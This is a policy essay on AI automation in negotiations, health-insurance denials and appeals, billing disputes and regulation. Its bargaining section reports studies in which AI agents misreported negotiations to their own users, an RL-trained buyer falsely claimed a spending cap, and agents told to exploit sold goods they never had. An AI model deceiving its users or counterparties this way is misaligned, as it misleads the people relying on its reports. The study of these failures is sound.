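Knowing its customers well may not help a company whose AI agent bargains with them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents often fail to profit from such knowledge. Two copies of the same model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

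The informed agents understood the list and usually identified the other side's priorities correctly in their recorded reasoning. But sellers mostly used this information to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for enough in return. On a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable deal and 1 is the ideal, informing only the seller raised the buyer's average result from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Making both agents plan what to concede and what to demand before each offer did not produce more efficient deals.

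Training can teach an agent to bargain harder. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model as a buyer by trial and error, rewarding it for the share it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. Against GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, as the seller, the trained buyer scored 0.41, while GPT-5.4 scored only 0.18 as the buyer. The trained buyer closed fewer deals, 75% compared with 91%. In one negotiation, it falsely told the seller that it could "go no higher" than $30, although its budget was $56.

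A small model may be good enough at negotiating even without special training. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained several small models as sellers. One with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched two leading models before training and outscored them afterwards. One very small model improved mainly against a buyer from the same model family as its training partners, so success against one opponent may not carry over to others.

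These results imply that money and scale give an organisation an advantage beyond being able to pay for the best model. A dealer that sells thousands of cars can train an agent to bargain over those sales and measure whether it works. A household that buys a car every eight years cannot do this on its own, although a company or consumer group could train one agent for many households.

Dishonesty can also look like bargaining skill. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace and told the same models either to trade normally or to exploit other traders. The instruction to exploit raised average earnings from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly because agents sold items they had never had. In Anthropic's market, the instructions called for tougher haggling rather than fraud.

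### Losses that nobody reports

People who received an insurer's refusal or a Robodebt letter at least knew that something had gone wrong. A bad bargain looks like a success to the agent's owner, because the agent has bought what they wanted. Someone who does not know that they overpaid has no reason to complain, so even a free complaints procedure would not help. Similarly, a patient whose appeal failed because the appeal tool wrote a poor letter could blame the case and not complain about the tool.

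Customers who don't notice a loss keep doing business with the company. They also have no reason to switch to a better agent, so the developer of their current agent faces little pressure to improve it. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that contests between people's agents are a new source of inequality, and that patterns of use are much harder to change once entrenched.

If a retailer's agent gains an extra $2.45 on each of a million sales, the retailer makes an extra $2.45 million, but each customer loses too little to investigate. This is mostly a transfer from customers to the retailer, whereas contested refusals also waste work. But some value can also be lost, since the deals that Haiku agents failed to make in Anthropic's market might have benefited both parties.

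Even a customer who suspects a bad bargain may have no grounds for an appeal. An insurer's coverage rules determine whether a refusal was wrongful, but usually no rule sets the right price for a used bike. Regulators also have no equivalent of an appeal or overturn rate to alert them. Anthropic could detect the loss because it ran the same market several times and assigned the models at random. A large retailer could run similar tests on its own sales, but each customer sees only a few prices.

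A person's own agent may also give them an inaccurate account of a negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, a language model played a user who could talk to the agent but could not see what the two agents told each other. Agents misreported the negotiation to their own user in about 13% of these games. In one game, the agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so.

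The rate of misreporting varied from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Anthropic's market. Agents that misreported did not get noticeably better or worse deals, so a user could not have detected the misreporting from the final price.

Even a weak agent may help people who would otherwise have none. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts the early evidence that weaker agents lose, but argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms now have over their users. A weak agent that searches twenty shops might save its owner more than it loses by bargaining badly in one of them.

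People can also improve their results by staying involved. Pan and colleagues found that agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average than agents with only written instructions. Agents whose user talked with them only before the negotiation got about half of that gain, and agents whose user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you" got none of it. The simulated users had unlimited time, but a real person has to give up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

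## What happens when the other side automates too

A patient with an AI tool can appeal against a refusal in minutes instead of an afternoon. In the refusal model, easier appeals protect people with small claims, because the organisation can no longer count on them to give up. But the organisation may respond by automating more, and the two sides together may then spend more on arguing than before.

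### From denial letter to appeal

Holden Karau, a software engineer, built Fight Health Insurance, a program that drafts appeals against insurance denials, after years of disputes over her own medical care. According to KFF Health News' *Fight Health Insurance — With Help From AI* (2024), the patient scans the denial letter, converts the image to text and removes their name and address. They can add the plan's documents and an account of their situation. The program returns several drafts, which the patient can combine and edit.

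An early version of Karau's model generated an argument that an insurer should cover a procedure because of the "llama llama virus", which does not exist. Karau improved the model by training it on thousands of decisions, published by California, in which independent reviewers settled disputes about medical need. Each decision gives the diagnosis, the treatment and the reasoning. Because the reviewers are independent of the insurers, a model trained on their decisions is less likely to repeat insurers' uncorrected mistakes. The project cost about $10,000 and took a year of nights and weekends. Patients use it for free, and medical practices pay, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

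Counterforce Health, a company in North Carolina, helps patients appeal health insurance denials. Its system checks the denial against the plan's wording, medical literature, clinical guidelines and the rules on appeals, then drafts a letter that the patient can edit (HealthWell Foundation, 2026). Patients who want more help can work with a case manager. Triage Cancer, a charity, offers a free appeals tool that runs on Counterforce's software.

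### How well the letters work

In May 2025 Counterforce reported a success rate of over 50%, compared with 40% for appeals in general, according to GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*, published by Counterforce's sister company CareYaya, puts the rate at 70%.

Neither figure measures the effect of the letters alone, because success also depends on which denials people appeal. Independent reviewers in New York overturned 46.7% of the 51,394 denials that reached them between 2019 and 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. Healthcare Dive reports that the share was above 78% for home healthcare. A tool whose users mostly had strong cases could therefore reach 70% without improving anyone's chances. A fair test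 would give the tool to a random half of the people who wanted it and compare their results with the other half's.

*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on the quality of the letters. The researchers had ChatGPT-5 write 29 letters requesting approval for kidney drugs, and rated the clinical reasoning as strong in 26. Only one letter contained a false statement, which cited a trial of an anaemia drug to support a drug that lowers phosphate. But six had wrong or inconsistent diagnosis codes, usually for the stage of kidney disease, and an insurer may refuse a request over a wrong code. The researchers used simple invented cases and sent nothing to an insurer, so they could not measure approval rates. The model dates from September 2025, and newer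 ones may make fewer mistakes.

Better paperwork could help a lot in some disputes. According to VUMC, a university medical centre in Tennessee, 72% of failed appeals for drugs prescribed for an unapproved use were rejected for clerical reasons, such as missing records or citations. Software can often find a missing record if the hospital has it.

Little is known about how many patients use these tools, though about 300 people had tried Karau's within roughly three weeks of its first press coverage. Hospitals' use is growing slowly. According to HealthLeaders, the share of health systems using AI to prepare appeals rose from 14% to 21% for appeals on technical grounds and from 15% to 19% for those on clinical grounds.

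### The "arms race" in insurance review

In January 2026, Mello and colleagues published an article in *Health Affairs* on what they called an AI arms race in insurance review. They examined their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford's hospitals, the products vendors advertise, and research on how insurers and healthcare providers use AI.

Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up approval of clear cases and make requests for coverage more complete. Insurers cannot look into a patient's medical record. They rely on a summary, often by office staff with no clinical training, and may refuse treatment because a relevant fact is missing. Software that finds the fact before the request goes out saves both sides an appeal. The paper also predicts that AI will make appeals easier, which would correct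 some wrongful denials and discourage insurers from issuing others.

Stanford researchers fear that cheaper review will amplify the faults of a process that already delays care and wrongly refuses it. Insurers complain that doctors' documentation software inflates bills. Doctors, who can answer refusals with AI-written appeals, complain that insurers' software refuses care unfairly. But nobody has shown that AI has made wrongful denials more common. "No studies have compared rates of denials or wrongful denials" with and without AI, according to the Stanford article, quoted in Becker's *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. Insurers have not disclosed how long their staff spend on the files they refuse.

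Staff shortages still limit how many appeals hospitals file. In Stanford Medicine's *Michelle Mello on AI, Insurance Denials, and the Future of Health Policy* (2026), Mello says that about half of appeals succeed but that Stanford lacks the staff to appeal every denial. One of its tools therefore picks the denials most likely to be reversed, and another drafts the letters. If drafting and sending an appeal cost nothing, a hospital would have little reason to choose which denials to appeal.

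Some insurers may already be receiving appeals from hospitals that no longer choose which denials to appeal. Fawad Butt, a former chief data officer at UnitedHealthcare, told Healthcare Brew (*The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun*) that insurers with old technology face a "deluge of appeals" from providers whose software "essentially keeps appealing everything". Butt co-founded a company that sells AI agents to both sides, so he has an interest in the claim.

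### Higher billing codes and automatic cuts

Hospitals and insurers are also using automation in their dispute over how much a visit should cost. Doctors bill an office visit at a level that reflects its complexity, with level 5 the highest. An *ambient scribe*, software that listens to the visit and writes the record, may note conditions that a hurried doctor would have left out, and a fuller record can justify billing at a higher level.

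The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports what senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investors and federal agencies told a closed workshop in January. Participants concluded that providers' AI is raising billing levels and medical spending. In one group of hospitals, after doctors started using an AI scribe, visits by established patients billed at level 5 rose by 5% and those billed at level 4 by 7%, and revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month. That figure comes from a report on the products of Suki, which sells scribes. Another study found that scribes saved each doctor only about two hours a year.

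The higher bills may be accurate. Doctors who look after very sick patients may have been undercharging for years, and better records could direct more money to those patients. But if patients receive the same care as before, insurers and their members pay more for it. Axios quotes a researcher who says that good data for 2025 are not yet available.

Some insurers have responded by *downcoding*, which means paying for a lower level than the doctor billed. According to PHTI, they use algorithms to find and automatically adjust high-level bills that don't seem to match the records, or compare a doctor's billing with that of doctors with similar patients. Several insurers paused or withdrew such policies after doctors and state regulators objected. Nobody yet knows how much the cuts save.

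PHTI warns that the cuts may do the most harm to providers that never bought a scribe. Suppose an average visit costs an insurer $112. Half of its clinics adopt scribes and their average bill rises to $118, which raises the overall average to $115. If the insurer cuts every payment by 2.6% to get back to $112, the clinics with scribes receive about $115 a visit and the others about $109. The others have lost $3 a visit without changing anything, so they have a strong reason to buy a scribe too. Once they all have one and the insurer has cut payments again, every clinic is back at $112 and has to pay for the software. (These sums are invented. An insurer that cut only unusual bills would take more of the money from the clinics that raised them.)

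### A game that both sides can lose

A hospital and an insurer can each have good reason to automate even when both would be better off if neither did. Suppose automating lets each side gain $5 million a year from the other, the hospital through successful appeals and the insurer through refusals, and costs it $2 million for software and extra correspondence. If both automate, the gains cancel out and each is left $2 million worse off. The table gives the hospital's result and then the insurer's, in millions of dollars, compared with a year in which neither automates.

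| | Insurer does not automate | Insurer automates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital does not automate | 0, 0 | −5, +3 |
| Hospital automates | +3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If the insurer does not automate, the hospital gains $3 million by automating. If the insurer automates, the hospital loses $2 million if it automates too and $5 million if it doesn't. The hospital therefore automates in either case. By the same reasoning, so does the insurer, and each loses $2 million. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

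The result changes if the software also saves enough labour. Let T be what one side's software wins from the other, c what it costs, and s the staff time it saves its owner. Automating improves a side's own result by T + s − c, whatever the other side does. When both automate, each ends up with s − c. Both sides therefore automate and regret it when

s < c < T + s.

In the table, T is 5, c is 2 and s is 0. If the software also saved each side $3 million in staff time, both would end up $1 million better off.

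PHTI's workshop offers some evidence about which case applies. Participants thought AI may lower the cost of prior authorization for a single organisation, but saw no reduction across the system. Several described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about each request. One round of a request currently costs an insurer $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30, or about $70 in total. If AI cut the cost of a round by three-quarters, to $17.50, but led to five rounds instead of one, the total would rise to $87.50. But participants were reporting their experience and did not measure the number of rounds or their cost.

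A hospital and an insurer deal with each other for years, so they could agree to stop escalating, though each would find it hard to check what software the other uses. The game leaves out patients, who have no part in such an agreement and can lose even if both organisations gain. A higher billing level increases the share of the bill that many patients pay, and insurers that expect higher bills raise premiums.

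### When both sides save work

Automation is more likely to save work if the two sides have less to argue about, which in the game means a smaller T. An insurer and a clinic that run the same check on the same record should usually get the same answer, so neither gains much from a better-written argument.

Insurers often apply different rules at present. PHTI cites research on four large US insurers that together require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes. Only 3% of those codes are on all four insurers' lists. Medical criteria differ too, so one insurer may approve a request that another disputes. A federal rule requires many insurers to have electronic links for prior authorization by January 1, 2027, but an investor at the workshop pointed out that the rule covers how insurers exchange information, but not what they count as necessary care.

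Some companies are trying to settle coverage during the patient's visit. If a doctor wants 18 sessions of physical therapy and the guideline supports 12, the software can offer immediate approval of 12 and list what the insurer needs to see before it will approve the rest. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic, Optum reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials caused by missing information. Those are the company's own results, and PHTI considers such pilots too narrow to generalise from. The approach also works best when the disagreement is about paperwork. If a doctor and an insurer disagree about whether a cancer drug will help, sharing the record may only reveal the disagreement sooner.

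Rediger (2026), in *AI as Administrative Infrastructure*, argues more optimistically that AI can act as shared infrastructure that tracks results and finds errors before anyone submits a bill. This would make it easier to pay doctors for patients' health instead of for each service. Administration takes an estimated 15% to 30% of US health spending, so even a modest improvement would save a lot of money. But Rediger also accepts that both sides now have reasons to escalate, and that savings often go to someone other than the organisation that paid for the improvement. A clinic has little reason to spend $50,000 on software to prevent disputes if the insurer keeps the savings.

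### When individuals flood an institution

People with AI can also create work for organisations that still answer by hand. The open-source project curl maintains a free program for transferring data between computers. It used to pay a reward, or *bug bounty*, to people who reported security flaws. AI can generate a convincing report in seconds, but a maintainer has to read the code to find out whether the flaw exists.

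The curl project received seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026, and 20 in the first weeks of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. LWN describes several remedies that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had already tried. A form that asked people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, after which they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January the project stopped paying rewards to anyone, including honest researchers. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the rewards tempted too many people to invent flaws "in bad faith".

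By April, junk reports were no longer a problem, but the project had more reports to read than ever. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, puts the rate of reports at about double that of 2025, which was more than double that of earlier years. About 15% to 16% describe a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the surge in junk reports. Many of the others identify an ordinary bug. The improvement may be due to better AI, the end of the bounty, or both.

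If 100 reports used to contain 15 real vulnerabilities, 400 reports at the same rate contain 60. Everyone who uses curl is safer if the maintainers fix all 60, but the maintainers then have four times as many flaws to fix and 340 other reports to read, and they cannot charge the senders for the time. A real flaw also usually takes longer to deal with than an invented one, so better submissions do not remove the burden on the recipient.

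An insurer in the same position has more money and can hire staff or automate its replies. But it can pass the cost on to its members through premiums, and if it automates replies to valid appeals, patients would be no better off than before.

### Who remains exposed

Appeal tools may leave people who don't use them worse off. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, told PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* that insurers could use past claims to identify people who will not appeal, or who will not live long enough to finish an appeal. She did not say that any insurer does this. But an insurer able to predict this would profit by approving requests from people who use appeal tools and refusing the same requests from people who don't. The average appeal rate would then fall, and the insurer could cite the fall as evidence that its decisions had improved.

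Providers that serve poorer patients already do worse in billing disputes. In *Variation in medical claim denials*, Weinreb and Landon (2026) analysed 234 million claims from 2019, comparing *safety-net providers* with all others. Safety-net providers were the fifth of doctors and hospitals with the highest shares of low-income patients by standard measures.

| Service | First refused, safety-net | First refused, others | Still refused at the end, safety-net | Still refused at the end, others |
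|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' services | 13.6% | 9.2% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Hospital stays | 18.3% | 14.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Hospital outpatient care | 13.3% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 6.3% |

The percentages are shares of the claims' value at Medicare prices. Safety-net providers lost a larger share of their claims for doctors' services and hospital stays, but a slightly smaller share for outpatient care. They may have fewer billing staff or less negotiating power. Their patients also move in and out of coverage more often, and some of the refused bills may have been for care of little value. Weinreb and Landon could not see the reasons for the refusals, and their data predate today's AI tools.

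These differences could grow if the new tools go mainly to larger providers. PHTI cites federal data suggesting that providers without the tools are more often small, rural or independent. The National Rural Health Association told Healthcare Brew that rural hospitals already struggle to answer denials because they have fewer staff. Cheap software could help these hospitals most. Renew Wellness, a chain of physiotherapy clinics, says that a tool for requests and appeals cut hours of work to minutes, and that without the tool it would have to turn patients away.

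A bad letter can be worse than no letter if the patient trusts it. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of legal and medical texts for building letter generators, warns that careless use of poor ones harms the most vulnerable people. Counterforce's co-founder Neal Shah claims that its AI never makes up information, according to CityView, but also says that "the letter isn't where the game ends". Someone still has to send the letter and follow it up.

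AI tools can also fail to detect that a file lacks a necessary fact. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models on 222 cases under South Korea's rules for cancer drugs. The models correctly classified 86.5% to 98.6% of the cases that clearly did or did not qualify, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of those where the file didn't contain enough information to decide. A patient using such a tool might therefore send a confidently worded appeal that lacks the test result needed to win it.

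Whether a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital may depend on whether someone at home can lift them out of bed. Mello and colleagues point out that medical records often lack this kind of information, so the insurer's software and the patient's appeal tool can both miss it. A relative or nurse has to know that it matters and write it down.

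## Rules that put the cost back on the organisation that automates

Scholars of accident law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, known as the *cheapest cost avoider*. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* traces this idea to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the cheapest cost avoider has to pay for a loss, it will prevent the loss whenever prevention costs less.

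Pardolesi and Tassone write in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi wanted the law to keep three kinds of cost low. A wrongful denial can involve all three. Primary costs are the harm itself and the expense of preventing it. Secondary costs depend on who bears the loss. Frances Walter spent her life savings on care during her appeal, whereas an insurer could have spread the same sum over all its members. Tertiary costs are the costs of running the system, such as paying for reviewers and hearings.

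### When the organisation is the cheapest avoider

The organisation that deploys the software can usually prevent an error at the lowest cost. If a fault causes 1,000 wrongful refusals a year and an engineer can fix it for $5,000, prevention costs $5 per refusal in the first year. In the refusal model, a claimant spends $60 to contest one refusal, and winning doesn't fix the fault for other claimants.

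If a request lacks a test result, the doctor who has the result can usually prevent a refusal with less effort than the organisation deciding the request. The same goes for a benefit recipient who has last month's payslip, but it is less true of the five-year-old payslips that people were expected to find under Robodebt.

Sometimes either side could have prevented the mistake. The doctor could have attached the test result, or the insurer could have asked for it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that if neither side knows which of them a court will decide could have prevented the harm at lower cost, both take too little care. A rule can settle this in advance, for example by requiring the insurer to name the missing document and keep the request open for two weeks, after which the doctor would be responsible for the delay.

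*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes asking which side is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. A regulator can apply this test without knowing the cheapest way to prevent a mistake. When outsiders cannot inspect the software, the better-placed side is normally the organisation running it.

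### Penalties and audits in the refusal model

In the refusal model, an organisation gains $99 on average by refusing a valid $1,000 claim that the claimant contests. It loses 80% of these contests, so a penalty for each loss would make refusing unprofitable if it exceeded $99 ÷ 0.8, or about $124.

Someone with a valid $20 claim still gives up because contesting a refusal costs $60, and the organisation saves $19 after spending $1 to refuse. A penalty paid to the state does not give the claimant a reason to contest. If the penalty goes to the claimant, contesting becomes worthwhile when the penalty exceeds $55, bringing the total with the claim above $75. The organisation would then rather pay the $20 claim than spend $100 handling the contest.

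Random audits also cover refusals that nobody contests. If auditors check 1% of refusals and recognise every wrongful one, the fine must exceed $1,900 to outweigh a gain of $19 from refusing a valid claim. The table shows how large each penalty must be to make such a refusal unprofitable.

| | $1,000 claim, contested | $20 claim, otherwise uncontested |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per reversal, paid to the state | Above $124 | No amount is enough |
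| Penalty per reversal, paid to the claimant | Above $124 | Above $55 |
| Fine after a random audit of 1% of refusals | Above $9,900 | Above $1,900 |

A penalty for reversals can backfire if the organisation decides the appeals itself, as Medicare Advantage insurers do at the first stage. If a $124 penalty led it to grant 60% of valid appeals instead of 80%, it would gain about $225 from refusing the $1,000 claim, more than twice what it gained without the penalty. If lawmakers penalised only reversals by an outside reviewer, an insurer could refuse many claims and avoid the penalty by reversing itself whenever someone appealed.

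Paying the penalty to claimants also becomes riskier once they have AI tools. If contesting costs $1 and an invalid claim succeeds one time in ten, a $56 penalty would bring in an average of $5.60 per invalid appeal. Audits do not reward people for sending more appeals.

The main difficulty with audits is that they cover so few denials. The inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019 reviewed about 250 files, or about one for every 16,000 of the 4.1 million denials in 2024. At that rate, the fine would have to exceed $310,000 to deter an insurer from wrongly denying a $20 claim. A regulator could instead use the sample to estimate how many denials were wrongful and charge for all of them, as Medicare already does when it recovers overpayments from doctors. If 13.3% of denials were wrongful, as the audit found, insurers would owe about $55 million for 2024 at $100 per wrongful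 denial. Given the audit's margin of error, the total could be between $36 million and $79 million, so a regulator would want a larger sample.

### US federal rules

Most current rules tell organisations how to make decisions but do not charge them for each mistake. This matters when refusals take little work to issue. A driver who is liable only for careless driving has no reason to consider the accidents that happen despite taking care when deciding how far to drive. Similarly, an insurer that follows the required procedure has no reason to consider the mistakes that still occur when deciding how many requests to review.

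According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers may not use software that ignores a patient's circumstances to decide that care is unnecessary, and a health professional must review any denial made on that ground. Mello and colleagues point out that the federal rules do not require insurers to have a process for making sure they comply. The rules for Medicaid plans run by private insurers require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny care, but they don't mention AI.

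Private employers' plans must give each claim a "full and fair" review. Regulators have not explained what this means when an insurer uses AI, but one case suggests a minimum. The Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing medical need in each case. The resulting settlement created a fund to compensate enrollees for improper denials.

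Since January 2026, another federal rule, issued by CMS in 2024, has required Medicare Advantage and Medicaid insurers to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. They must also give a specific reason for each denial and publish their approval and denial rates every year. Insurers on the federal marketplace must give reasons and publish rates too, but the new deadlines do not apply to them.

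In the refusal model, giving a specific reason lowers k, the cost of contesting a refusal. If it cuts k from $60 to $20, people will contest refusals of valid claims above $25 instead of $75. A letter that also stated how often appeals succeed would help the pessimistic claimant described earlier, who would then contest refusals of claims above $75 instead of $200.

Patients and regulators cannot tell from published denial rates or from overturn rates how many denials were wrong. An error rate from a random audit would be more informative.

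### Exempting doctors with good records

A 2021 Texas law exempts a doctor from prior authorization for a service if the insurer approved at least 90% of the doctor's recent requests for it. WISeR's planned exemptions use the same threshold.

According to estimates from PHTI's workshop, each round of a request costs the insurer about $45 and the doctor about $25. Reviewing 100 requests for one round each therefore costs them about $7,000 in total. If ten of the requests are unjustified, an exemption from review saves money overall as long as the unjustified treatments cost less than $700 each on average. The insurer saves only $4,500 of review costs, so it would offer the exemption voluntarily if those treatments cost less than $450 each on average.

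If software then cuts the insurer's cost to $1 a request, the insurer saves only $100 by exempting the doctor, and would do so only if the unjustified treatments cost less than $10 each. The doctor's office still spends $2,500 on the same 100 requests. Cheap review removes the insurer's reason to exempt good doctors, which strengthens the case for requiring exemptions by law. These figures hold only if doctors don't order more unnecessary treatment once nobody checks, so a regulator would have to sample their records from time to time.

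### California and other states

California's SB 1120 sets some of the most detailed rules for insurers. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide that care is unnecessary. The software must consider the patient's own history and may not rely solely on group data. An insurer that capped a patient's stay at the length predicted from similar patients would have trouble meeting that standard. Insurers must also periodically review the software's results and let the state inspect the software.

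Other states have adopted parts of this approach. KFF gives these examples:

- Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary.
- Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to patients, doctors and the state.
- Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect automated review systems at any time.

Utah's rule addresses a common lack of disclosure. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

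These laws mostly cover decisions about medical need. Marketplace insurers cited a lack of medical need for only 5% of the bills they refused in 2024, so a similar law might not affect most of their refusals. State laws also generally do not bind employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, because a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts them. Most workers with employer insurance are in such plans.

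### Colorado's two new laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required organisations to guard against discrimination and assess their systems every year. Its replacement mainly requires them to tell people about automated decisions and let them object (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers insurance, health care, public benefits, jobs, housing, lending and education.

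Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, if software materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask for the data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision. A human signature alone is not enough, because the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and may not "default to the system output".

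The law also has gaps. The organisation has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could exclude the small claims that people are least able to pursue. The law exempts certain fraud-prevention activities, so a state agency might argue that it does not cover a system like Michigan's MiDAS.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties go up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 an organisation usually has 60 days to correct a violation before it faces a penalty. In the model, a $20,000 fine would deter an organisation from refusing a valid $20 claim if auditors checked about one refusal in 1,000. But the fine is for failing to notify or review, so an organisation that follows the procedure and still decides wrongly owes no fine.

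A second law applies specifically to insurers and others that use AI to review health care. One of its stated aims is to prohibit automated systems from refusing coverage "without qualified human review", according to the Colorado General Assembly. Legislators narrowed the law considerably before the governor signed it on June 2, 2026, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted*. It also covers companies that manage drug benefits, and it too takes effect in January 2027 (the Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026)).

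California's privacy regulations, which apply from the same month, take a different approach. According to DLA Piper (2026), people can opt out of automated decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer.

### When human review is nominal

All these rules rely heavily on a person who checks the software's work, and the time that person spends largely determines how much each rule costs the organisation. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $50, as much as the clerk in the refusal model. A review of 1.2 seconds, the reported average for Cigna's doctors, costs five cents. Either review can satisfy a law that requires only a doctor's decision.

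More time for reviewers may not be enough if the software has already shaped the file. Mello and colleagues call much of this review "toothless". They worry that an AI-written summary will sway the reviewer and that insurers press reviewers to follow the software's recommendations. UnitedHealth's reported target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction would be an example of such pressure. Mello and colleagues do not measure how often summaries change decisions, so the size of the summaries' effect in insurance is unknown.

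One proposal would require insurers to attest that a professional assesses complex requests without seeing an AI-curated summary or a recommendation to deny. Its proponents accept that this would save less time. Colorado's broader law takes nearly the opposite position by exempting tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The exemption makes sense for a tool that sorts pages by date, but a summary can leave out the therapist's note that a patient still cannot stand. The reviewer may then refuse the claim even though the software gave no score or recommendation.

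A regulator could test whether reviewers exercise their own judgement. It could have an insurer give the same random sample of files to two groups of doctors, and show only one group the AI's summary and recommendation. If that group refused far more requests, the software would be influencing its decisions. The regulator could also insert files with a known mistake and count how many the reviewers catch. Counting how often reviewers reject the AI's recommendations would be easier but would give weaker evidence. Independent doctors found that about 13% of denials in 2019 were wrong, so reviewers who reject only one proposed denial in 1,000 either have exceptionally good software or aren't checking it.

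### The federal effort to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order targets laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" and threatens to withhold some federal grants from states that have them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). States still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

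The order has had some effect in court. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's original law in April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law's discrimination rules were unconstitutional. Colorado suspended enforcement and replaced the law the following month. In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case concerned insurers' reviews.

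Only Congress can override state laws nationwide, and two drafts from 2026 would do so to different degrees. A House draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably not affect SB 1120, because SB 1120 governs how insurers use AI. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

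Congress seemed unlikely to act before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they could lead to a federal standard. The White House says it would preserve general consumer protection laws, and KFF says it is unclear whether rules on insurers' use of AI would survive. For now, ERISA limits state protection more than any of these efforts.

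### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers both companies and public agencies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

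Because of the word "solely", an organisation could avoid the rule by adding a nominal human reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a predicted length of stay might count as a decision if an insurer's staff nearly always followed it.

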